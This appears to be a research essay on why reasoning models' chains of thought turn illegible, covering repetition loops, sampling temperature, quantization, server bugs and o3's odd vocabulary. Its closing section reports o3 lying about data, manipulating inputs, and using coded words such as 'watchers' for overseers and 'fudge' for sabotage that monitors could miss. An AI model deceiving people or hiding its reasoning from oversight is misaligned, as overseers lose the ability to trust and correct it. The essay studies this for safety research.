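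Some language switches seem likely to come late, such as those at "Final Answer", which belongs at the end, and those that occur when a model gets stuck, which can happen only after it has worked on a problem for a while. Li and colleagues also print an English trace about converting imaginary currencies. The model works out the answer in English, states in one Chinese sentence that the consistent result is 6, and returns to English to finish. This late switch on an English prompt is harmless, but it is a single example.

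The best evidence suggests that hesitation does not simply rise late in the trace. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence and made the model answer, to find the sentence at which its confidence in its final answer rose the most. They then compared the share of sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" before and after that point. The shares were similar, and no word shifted in the same direction in all three models they tested. Their benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, but they did not test QwQ.

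Their finding may not hold for every trace, because they kept only those in which the reasoning made the model much more confident of the correct answer. This leaves out cases where the model never found the correct answer, in which hesitation would be most likely to build up. The comparison is also coarse. One of the models, Gemma 4, typically settled on its answer within the first quarter of the trace, so "after" covers most of what it wrote, and a rise in the last few paragraphs might not show.

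No independent study appears to have graded QwQ's traces by position, so whether they become less legible towards the end remains unknown.

### How much of the score is illegible text

Garbled text probably accounts for only a small part of QwQ's score, and possibly none, but the published results aren't enough to calculate a percentage. lbernick quotes garbled strings from the original R1 data but none from QwQ, and ends by asking readers for examples of illegible reasoning. However, although Chinese and hesitation go with high scores, they may not explain all of them. A trace can contain both sensible Chinese and a garbled paragraph, and we can't tell from GPT-4o's score which one raised it.

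Reading the high-scoring traces that have no Chinese and little hesitation would quickly narrow this down. If they are just dense chemistry, little would remain of the original finding for QwQ. Even a few strings like those from Targon would show that the model, or the way its host runs it, does produce garbled text.

Measuring how much garbled text the traces contain, and where, would take human readers who know both Chinese and chemistry. They could divide one trace for each of the 100 questions into ten equal parts and label each part as garbled, foreign, repetitive, confused or clear, using more than one label where needed. Including traces with low scores would show what GPT-4o misses as well as what it wrongly flags, and having two people label the same parts would show whether the categories are clear enough to use. If the readers found no garbled text in any of the 100 final parts,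 the true share of QwQ traces with garbled endings on similar questions would probably be below about 3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

Ideally, the readers would not know which part of a trace they were grading, because they might expect the end to be worse. But a paragraph from the middle of a synthesis problem can look like nonsense to someone who hasn't seen the abbreviations defined. Giving each reader the question and a list of the trace's abbreviations would supply much of the missing context without revealing where in the trace the paragraph came from.

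## Distilled models at low temperature: repetition loops

On the *DeepSeek-R1* model card, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, for R1 and its distilled models to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". On the *QwQ-32B* model card, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 instead of greedy decoding, also to avoid endless repetition, and a top-k of 20 to 40 to filter out rare tokens.

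DeepSeek warns of both repetition loops, which come from too little randomness, and incoherent text, which comes from too much. Either can set in after a good start, so either could explain a report that a trace deteriorated towards the end, but only excess randomness produces garbled text. Jose's remark that a low temperature reduces illegible text is plausible, but a user who lowers it too far will run into loops.

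### Too predictable or too random

Both failures are older than reasoning models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues had OpenAI's 762-million-parameter GPT-2 Large continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability, the model began a sentence about a scientific study and then repeated the name of one Mexican university over and over. When they instead sampled each token from the model's full distribution, with no cut-off or change of temperature, the story turned to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" that live in a desert "uninterrupted by town".

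The probability of successive tokens in human text rises and falls, so a decoding method that always maximizes probability produces text quite unlike it. Unrestricted sampling fails because it draws too often from the many improbable tokens, which Holtzman and colleagues call the "unreliable tail", and each bad token makes it harder for the model to return to normal text. GPT-2's nonsense is still mostly grammatical English, and much less garbled than the worst of Targon's traces.

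DeepSeek has since changed its advice. For its V4 series, previewed in 2026, it recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 1.0 to users who run the models themselves. These values leave the model's distribution unchanged, and Holtzman and colleagues got incoherent text when they sampled from GPT-2 this way. DeepSeek doesn't explain the change, but V4 presumably gives unsuitable tokens much less probability than GPT-2 did. Together AI, a provider, recommends the same values for V4 Pro and warns that lower temperatures "can collapse the reasoning trace", but doesn't describe a collapsed trace. Developers now usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), so a temperature that suits one model may be wrong for another.

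When the model is reasoning, DeepSeek's own API accepts a temperature setting without an error but ignores it, according to DeepSeek's developer guide, *Thinking Mode*. A later Chinese edition, *思考模式*, adds that V4 Pro always uses a top-p of 0.95 when it can call tools and 1.0 when it cannot.

### How often open models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted loops in nine open reasoning models' responses to the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Each model attempted each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

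All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. At a temperature of zero, the rates were:

| Model | How it learned to reason | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitating R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitating R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitating R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 30% |
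| OpenThinker3-7B | Imitating QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Imitating OpenAI's o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | As above, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. But the student is also about a twentieth of the teacher's size, and smaller models looped more in every model family where the researchers could compare sizes.

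R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B make a better comparison because they are the same size and both build on Qwen2.5 models. Their looping rates were 37% and 4%, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Because their training data also differed, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from imitation itself. R1 was not among the nine models, so the study doesn't show whether the models distilled from it loop more than it does.

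Hard problems produced more loops, except in the two Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy ones. In each 15-problem test, Pipis and colleagues classed the five problems that a model solved most often at a temperature of 0.8 as easy and the five it solved least often as hard. At a temperature of zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer and then got stuck repeating announcements of it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

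The team also tested the OpenThinker and distilled Qwen models on GPQA Diamond, the source of Jose's questions. Smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and student models looped more than the teacher they were distilled from.

These percentages depend on what counts as a loop. When the team required only 10 repeats of a 10-token sequence, QwQ's looping rate at temperature zero rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same long formula.

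By contrast, a later study, *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. It introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, including long division to many decimal places and logical paradoxes. But the study also counted loops of repeated sentences and repeated digits separately, and the sentence loops became less common with size. Their rate fell from 44.9% to 36.0% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen models, and from 10.4% to 4.3% between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a newer series. In Qwen3, digit loops became more common with size, so the overall rate hides the decline in sentence loops.

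The argument about distillation is stronger. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1-0528 repeated sentences in 6.3% of its responses, less often than Qwen3-8B. Distillation therefore doesn't always cause frequent loops, even in a small model.

Loops are also much less common on ordinary questions. With the decoding settings Duan and colleagues call "balanced", QwQ looped on 0.5% of a sample from SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. None of the R1 distillations looped on more than 7.5%. Unless Jose's code set a very low temperature, loops probably contributed little to QwQ's high illegibility scores. This is consistent with lbernick's finding that repetition was not associated with higher scores.

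### From a sensible start to a loop

A repetition loop can form gradually, as in one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's traces on an AIME problem. In the problem, the letters A to L are split at random into six pairs, each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. Using greedy decoding, the model restates the problem accurately and gives the correct formula for the number of possible pairings, $12!/(2^6 \cdot 6!) = 10{,}395$.

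The model then states several times, in slightly different wording, that the two letters in each word go in alphabetical order. It stops repeating this when it notes that the last word is the largest in the list, but then restates the question repeatedly. Finally it considers pairs that contain G and returns to the letter-order rule. Its sentences shrink to variants of "the word is the two letters in order", which it repeats without ever giving an answer. The solution would have advanced if the model had worked out that no two letters from H to L can form a pair, because their word would come after any word containing G.

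Pipis and colleagues cut this trace just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it, also with greedy decoding. QwQ never looped in five attempts. It produced two different continuations, one that reached the correct answer and one that missed a case. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in all five attempts from the same point. The team then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for key insights. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of QwQ's continuations and in 1 of OpenThinker3-1.5B's.

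In this trace the model repeated its reasoning before it began repeating the same wording. Duan and colleagues saw the same order in other models and used it to predict loops. A simple classifier monitoring a model's internal states flagged 64–76% of sentence loops in advance, depending on the model. The warnings came, on average, at least 1,300 tokens before the repetition, but the classifier also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal traces.

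### Why restating beats progress

Pipis and colleagues explain loops like this one with a simple model of imitation. Suppose that at some point in a trace the teacher restates a known fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the next step of the solution. The correct step depends on the problem, and the student cannot tell which of $n$ equally common candidates it is. The student can still learn how often the teacher restates something. If it gives restating the probability $q_0$ and candidate $i$ the probability $q_i$, then training it to predict the teacher's text minimises the average loss

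$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

while the probabilities must add up to one. The minimum lies at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$.

If the teacher restates with probability $p = 0.3$ and makes progress the other 70% of the time, greedy decoding from the teacher would always move forward. The student also gives restating a probability of 0.30, but it splits the other 0.70 equally among $n = 5$ candidates it can't tell apart, so each gets 0.14. Greedy decoding from the student therefore picks the restatement, which brings the model back to the same choice, and it restates again. With this value of $p$, three indistinguishable candidates are enough to cause the loop, since each would get about 0.23, which is less than 0.30.

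The team calls this risk aversion, although the derivation doesn't involve caution. Restating is more likely than the correct step because it is the same action in every context, while the correct step varies.

To test the idea, they trained a small model from scratch on walks through simple graphs. Each walk goes from a start point to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. At every step, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard, because every later point has a single exit. With greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. On graphs with shorter paths, it learned to choose correctly and the loops disappeared. Smaller models also looped on these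 graphs. A version with one layer instead of twelve returned from the junction to the start an average of 53 times per walk.

Loops can also form when no step is hard. In another version of the task, the training walks took one of the five paths at random and started again after each dead end. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly uneven, and the same path tended to have the highest probability each time the walk returned to the junction. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, however small the difference, so the model kept re-entering the same dead end. It entered its most-visited path about 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

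The model's second choice, which greedy decoding never selects, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, so this persistence does not come only from the model copying its last move.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on another AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and then repeated the same mistake several more times.

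### How repetition feeds itself

A loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried. In a simple example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

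*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the effect is stronger for sentences that were likely initially. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which makes loops more likely. A garbled passage is less likely to start a loop because its exact wording was improbable.

Ordinary training data could teach a model to repeat itself. If a text has already repeated a line ten times, it is probably a list, a chorus or an error, and an eleventh repetition is a good guess. Pipis and colleagues showed that a small amount of such data is enough. When they made one in every thousand training walks an endless loop, the model's probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant.

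Duan and colleagues trace the repetition to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. In the model they examined, attention went mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text is all copies of one sentence, little else affects what comes next.

A model that would otherwise have avoided a loop can fall into one when it continues another model's repetitive trace. In the trace about numbers divisible by 22, QwQ-32B corrected the student's mistake in all five attempts when it took over at the first contradiction. But all of its greedy continuations looped when it took over later, after the student had been repeating itself for some time.

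### What a higher temperature changes

The student in the worked example gives restating a probability of 0.30 and the correct step 0.14. Applying the temperature formula to its six options gives:

| Temperature | Restating | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model restates less than half the time, so it soon leaves the loop. But it still rarely takes the correct step, which the teacher takes 70% of the time. Even an extremely high temperature would only make the six options equally likely, at about 17% each. Randomness gets the model out of the loop but doesn't correct what it failed to learn, and the extra wrong steps make its traces longer.

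The graph experiments show this drawback. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the student's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The student reached the goal 72% of the time within a token limit under which the teacher could achieve near-perfect accuracy. The OpenThinker models likewise wrote longer traces than QwQ at temperatures where loops had almost disappeared.

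Raising the temperature works much better when the learning errors are small. In the version with five equally likely paths, every positive temperature tested raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's. Changing the training data so that the walks favoured untried paths also stopped the model from looping, even under greedy decoding.

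On LoopBench, loops of repeated digits persisted even at a temperature of 1. Newer small models also get stuck repeating themselves. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) report far more degenerate repetition from Qwen3.5-4B than from the similarly small reasoning model they trained.

### Telling a loop from garbled text

A trace that ends in a loop has deteriorated late, but a reader can still understand every sentence and see where progress stopped, which they can't do when the text is garbled. A monitor misses little by skipping the repeats.

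Token probabilities also distinguish loops from garbled text. In both AIME traces described above, the probability of the model's top choice rose towards 1 once the final loop had begun. A garbled passage should begin with tokens to which an undamaged copy of the model assigns low probability. A researcher could therefore use such a copy to score a suspect trace and check whether the token probabilities rise or fall sharply where the text goes wrong.

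Another check is to vary the temperature while keeping the server the same. Loops should become rarer and garbled text more common as the temperature rises. If a trace becomes illegible at a temperature of 0.2 but not at 0.8, the cause is probably a loop.

Loops also fit poorly with the pattern Jose reported, in which a clear final answer follows the illegible text, because a model that is still looping when it reaches the token limit gives no final answer. Loops might explain some of the responses from Targon and Azure that ran out of tokens. Searching the saved traces for repeated 30-token sequences would show whether they do.

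## Serving faults: quantization and misconfigured servers

Jose recalled leaving out providers that served a quantized R1. Quantization can change how a trace reads, but mainly by making it longer and more hesitant. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested QwQ-32B and four R1 distillations with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and science questions. They kept the temperature at 0.6 and top-p at 0.95 throughout.

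The unquantized models store each parameter in 16 bits. The researchers compressed them with three methods. GPTQ rounds the parameters one layer at a time and compensates for the error this causes in the layer's output. AWQ rescales the model so that rounding does less harm to the parameters that matter most. The researchers used GPTQ and AWQ at 4 and 3 bits. At 3 bits, each parameter can take only eight values within its group of 128. They used FlatQuant at 8 and 4 bits. It also lowers the precision of the model's intermediate results, including the key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens that the attention mechanism reads at every step.

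The smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, suffered most. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, its results were:

| Version | Correct answers | Mean trace length (tokens) | Errors | Errors after reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 85.6% | 5,156 | 72 | 19 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 71.6% | 6,813 | 142 | 39 |
| FlatQuant, 4 bits | 66.4% | 8,041 | 168 | 64 |
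| AWQ, 3 bits | 47.0% | 23,444 | 265 | 139 |

The last column counts traces in which the model found the right answer and then abandoned it. GPT-5 sorted the errors, using instructions that the team had tuned until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. Abandoned answers rose from 26% of errors in the original model to 52% under AWQ. They made up 27% under GPTQ, so GPTQ seems to have roughly doubled errors of every kind. The two methods gave very different results at the same number of bits, perhaps partly because the team calibrated GPTQ on reasoning traces and AWQ on general text.

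One problem asks for the largest eight-digit integer in base 2. Both the original and the 3-bit AWQ version work out that it is 255. The original finishes in about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit version goes on to consider whether "eight-digit" means something else or the phrasing is a trick. Its text is tedious but legible throughout, and it never gives an answer.

### Why quantization adds hesitation

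To find out where quantization matters, Lotfi and colleagues ran the 16-bit and 3-bit AWQ versions of the small model on identical text and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference with the KL divergence

$$D = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ is the original model's distribution over tokens $v$ and $q$ is the quantized model's. It is zero when the two agree. It was largest where the original model was already uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between divergence and uncertainty. The tokens that the quantized model chose at such positions included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively". The two versions agreed most closely on mathematical symbols and formatting.

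Rounding affects the text more when the model is uncertain about the next token. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and rounding narrows the gap between their scores by 0.5. If the gap was 6, the likelier token's probability falls from 99.8% to 99.6%, and the text almost certainly continues as before. If the gap was 0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 50%, and the divergence is about 80 times as large. Hesitation words such as "Wait" were two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at uncertain positions as elsewhere. Each extra "Wait" can start another line of reasoning, with more uncertain positions.

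But rounding errors might make "Wait" less likely as often as they make it more likely, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why hesitation increases. Lotfi and colleagues offer the argument as an intuition and don't claim a complete causal account. Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they subtracted a constant from the scores of 50 hesitation words at every step. This cut the AWQ version's abandoned answers from 139 to 58 and its total errors from 265 to 194. They chose the constant based on results from the same problems, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. But penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect on accuracy or length, and making the hesitation words more likely made traces far longer.

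None of this looks like the garbled R1 traces. This kind of rounding barely affects confident choices, such as the second half of a word the model has already begun, so spelling and grammar should survive. Extra hesitation could still raise an illegibility score, given how GPT-4o graded QwQ's traces. But even severe quantization had little effect on the length of those traces. On GPQA Diamond, QwQ averaged 10,071 tokens at 16 bits, 10,121 with 3-bit AWQ and 9,252 with 3-bit GPTQ.

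Quantizing to 8 bits makes even less difference. FlatQuant at 8 bits changed the four distilled models' average accuracy by between −1.9 and +1.2 percentage points, and their average trace length by less than 4%. Cloudflare, which hosts open models, reports similar results in *Smaller, faster, safer*. Switching the key-value cache from 16 to 8 bits for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 changed scores by no more than one point on five public benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks need only short answers, so they would not reveal a fault that appears after thousands of tokens.

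One such fault did affect vLLM, an open-source program that many providers use to serve models. The developers of vLLM tested whether a model could find a single fact in a text of about 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was 91% with 16-bit attention and 13% with 8-bit attention on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Attention computes a weighted sum over all the tokens so far,

$$o = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the stored value for token $i$ and $a_i$ is its weight. The chips kept the running total at lower precision than the software assumed, as jmkuebler (2025) explained in *Add two-level accumulation for SM90 FP8 FWD to mitigate long-context accuracy drops*, so the error could build up as $n$ grew. With jmkuebler's correction, accuracy returned to 89%, according to the course notes *Lecture 36*.

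This fault clearly worsens with length, but the reported symptom was a failure to retrieve information, with no mention of garbled text. The length was also far greater than GPQA questions require. In Lotfi and colleagues' tests, the unquantized models' traces on those questions averaged between 9,500 and 12,000 tokens.

### Faults that put stray words into text

ChatGPT wrote nonsense for several hours in February 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so training for reasoning cannot have been the cause. Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) mentions nonexistent words and incomplete sentences. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an update that made the low-level programs running the model return wrong results on some configurations of graphics processors. The model then chose slightly wrong numbers for its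 tokens, which translated into unrelated words. OpenAI doesn't say whether long responses were worse.

The closest match to R1's mixture of languages comes from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration, introduced on 25 August 2025, on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English responses, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and Opus 4 and 4.1 for a few days, but not copies of the models on other companies' platforms. Anthropic doesn't link it to length either. If every token is equally likely to be affected, a longer response will contain more stray characters, but not a higher proportion of them.

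Another fault from the same period affected the step that picks the most probable tokens before sampling. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest, so the step sometimes dropped the most probable token. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

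Losing the top token does the most damage where the model is most certain, which is the opposite of rounding. If two continuations have probabilities of 50% and 45%, losing the first still leaves a sensible alternative. If the only sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, losing it forces the sampler to choose from the remaining 0.1%. A word could then break off partway and continue as another, as in some of the garbled R1 traces. Anthropic doesn't report text that bad from this fault, and nothing published shows that Targon had the same one.

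Bugs in the software for open models can do much more damage. SGLang, another program for serving them, had a bug that affected some copies of DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's architecture. An 8-bit cache stores rescaled numbers, and the software multiplies them by a correction factor when it reads them. *Fix TRT-LLM MLA backend applying k_scale to BF16 KV cache in BMM1* (debo3, 2026) reports that SGLang also applied this factor to 16-bit caches, which need no correction. The factor was typically between 0.02 and 0.06, so it made the attention scores far too small.

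Suppose two earlier tokens have attention scores of 8 and 0. The first should receive 99.97% of the attention they share. With a factor of 0.06, the scores become 0.48 and 0, and the first token's share falls to 62%. Across a whole prompt, the model can barely distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. In debo3's test of ten prompts at a temperature of zero, no reply was coherent. A request to explain quantum computing produced the word "Quantum" 28 times, and a question about photosynthesis produced fragments and symbols. After the correction, all ten replies were coherent.

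That text was garbled from the first few words. Similarly, SongXiaoMao reported in *vllm reply garbled* that a preview version of QwQ printed only exclamation marks under vLLM. Downloading the model again and updating the software fixed the problem. Targon's fault must have been milder or more intermittent than these, because more than a third of its R1 responses were correct.

DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro model also produced garbled text when SGLang ran it on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. SGLang had mishandled the scale factors used in low-precision arithmetic when generating one token at a time. The 2026 release notes for SGLang version 0.5.12.post1 list a fix.

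### Faults that can begin partway through

A server that handles many requests at once can also mix up their memory. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled text, repetition and rare characters from GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, during complex programming tasks. Zhipu processes prompts on one group of machines and generates responses on another, and the first group sends its key-value caches to the second. When a request ended early, the system could give that request's memory to a new one before all the old data had arrived. The late data then overwrote part of the new request's cache.

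If the late data arrived after the new response had begun, the text could start normally and then go wrong. The account gives no failure rates by length, but the programming tasks had long inputs, and the faults appeared only under heavy load. Zhipu's engineers could not reproduce them in an ordinary set-up. When they simulated heavy traffic, 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests failed.

Zhipu now detects both garbled and repetitive text through speculative decoding, a time-saving technique in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the full model accepts those that fit its own probabilities. The model tends to accept very few drafted tokens when text is garbled and unusually many when it is repetitive. The server stops a response if the average accepted run is below 1.4 tokens once the response is more than 128 tokens long, or if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%. Cloudflare guards against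 the underlying cache mix-up by tagging each block of cache memory and stopping any request whose tags don't match, which reduces speed by less than 1%.

One user report, alexchenyu's *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, links stray text to long prompts. It describes a quantized R1-0528 that sometimes inserted the Chinese character 极 into English text, and gives prompts of more than 50,000 tokens as the way to reproduce the problem. The suggested cause, a mismatch between quantization and the tokenizer, is a guess. Isolated wrong characters are much less damaging than Targon's garbled passages, and GPQA questions are far shorter than 50,000 tokens.

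### How to check a deployment

The obvious first test is to run a standard benchmark on each provider and compare the results with the developer's. A large shortfall suggests a serving fault, but detecting a small one takes many responses. With accuracy around 40%, a researcher would need about 2,400 independent responses from each of two providers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. That is eight times as many as in Jose's main R1 run.

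A normal score doesn't rule out a fault. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems of 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects 4 requests in 10,000 has only about an 11% chance of appearing in a run of 300. A short test could also easily miss a fault confined to certain servers. In the worst hour of a separate routing error, Anthropic sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for longer inputs, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong servers.

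A researcher can test directly for a serving fault by sending the same prompts to a reference deployment, which could be the developer's own service or a copy the researcher runs with trusted software. In *Gibberish output from NVFP4 quantized Ministral on VLLM*, a user reported that Mistral's Ministral model, which they had quantized to 4 bits, wrote coherent text with one software library and only gibberish with vLLM. The quantized model was the same in both cases, so quantization alone could not explain the gibberish.

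At a temperature of zero, a researcher can compare the two texts word for word. When debo3 ran an ordinary copy of DeepSeek-V3 before and after the correction to SGLang, all ten outputs were identical. At higher temperatures, even a healthy server will give different responses to the same prompt, so the researcher has to compare rates of garbled text over many prompts. Comparing next-token probabilities on fixed text, as Lotfi and colleagues did, avoids this randomness but is possible only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

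If the reference produces readable text, the model can run under those settings without garbling its output. Readable text from the suspect provider is weaker evidence that its server works correctly, because a fault may appear only under heavy traffic. With Anthropic's token-selection bug, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Checking whether final answers are garbled also helps, because the same server produces the trace and the answer. nostalgebraist had seen R1 lapse into unrelated words in both. Garbled answers are strong evidence of a serving fault, since DeepSeek trained R1 to give readable ones. Clear answers are much weaker evidence against one. If a server inserts a short burst of stray tokens at random, on average once every 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token trace has a 63% chance of containing at least one burst, but a 500-token answer has only a 5% chance.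 Most garbled traces would then end in a clear answer, provided that the model recovers after each burst.

A fairer test would compare equal amounts of trace and answer text. The researcher could ask the same server for stories or other long, ordinary prose until the answers contain as many tokens as the traces did. If the stray words come from random bursts on the server, they should appear about as often in these answers as in the traces.

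## o3 and small trained models: odd language that comes from training

The best-known illegible traces outside Jose's data come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A faulty provider cannot explain them, because OpenAI trained o3 and took part in the study that published the traces. The garbled R1 text also jumped between fragments of many languages, while o3's traces keep repeating a few English words, such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade". A server that picked tokens badly would be unlikely to keep picking the same words.

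### Traces from o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the study in September 2025. In one trace, o3 decides to lie about scientific data and uses the phrase "synergy customizing illusions", which Andresen quotes in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*. Other traces are much clearer. In one, o3 has instructions to minimise environmental harm, but the user wants the cheapest supplier. o3 writes that it has manipulated the inputs and that this is deceptive.

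Some of o3's odd language is garbled text, but some is a private vocabulary that a patient reader can decode. According to Andresen, "watchers" seems to mean human overseers and "fudge" seems to mean sabotage, while "illusions" and "overshadows" seem to change meaning with the context.

The odd words are common. Participants in a later online discussion cited the study's counts, in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. At that rate, a word that makes up one in ten million words on the web would make up six in every thousand in the reasoning traces. The odd words were also more frequent on GPQA questions than in the tests of deception, so the subject of deception doesn't explain them. The pseudonymous researcher 1a3orn had suspected that the published examples were extremely unrepresentative, but accepted that the words are common after seeing the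 counts.

nostalgebraist has described how o3's traces on GPQA develop. They typically begin in odd but readable prose and soon become opaque, while R1's traces on the same benchmark are long but fluent throughout. This matches the pattern that Jose reported, in a model with no outside provider. But it is one reader's impression, without a count of traces or a record of where the change occurs. nostalgebraist illustrated it with a chemistry question. R1 debated in ordinary sentences whether a compound's name made sense, whereas o3 started on the geometry of a ring and was soon writing "vantage illusions parted" between its remarks.

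nostalgebraist also asked o3 to think about a string of its own favourite odd words until it had worked out what they meant. The model counted letters, tried initials and ciphers, and found nothing. Partway through, it fell into a loop of the very words it was analysing, then moved on without noticing the connection. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the September 2025 study, objected that a model may treat words in a user's message differently from words in its own trace, so this failure doesn't show that the words are useless to it. Other users asked an OpenAI model directly what "marinade" meant. One got a tidy definition, a constraint that must be kept, but another who asked several times got unrelated answers. A model's own account of its vocabulary is poor evidence for either view.

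METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, found similar non-standard language in the traces of OpenAI's later model GPT-5. Excerpts contain the words "illusions" and "overshadow", and sometimes a stray quotation mark in place of a word. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported limited evidence that such language had become less frequent. Andresen sees steady improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 and suspects that OpenAI fixed the problem deliberately.

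The improvement didn't extend to the use of non-Latin scripts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, as Schoen quotes it, gives their share of tokens as 0.55%, about 34 times GPT-5's 0.016%. Apollo found that the non-Latin words often made sense in context, which suggests language switching more than garbling. They were more frequent when the model was already in a repetitive loop.

### What changed during o3's training

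The most direct evidence that training changed o3's language comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya published with OpenAI in March 2026. They examined checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training. They tested the checkpoints in scenarios such as one that pushes the model to falsify a log and one that sets an impossible programming task.

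o3 rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first, but used them more often as training went on. A growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only after extensive reading by hand, because they look ordinary, unlike "illusions" or "disclaim". This also makes them easier for a monitor to miss, since a remark about an "aggregator" in a task about data logs would probably look like part of the task.

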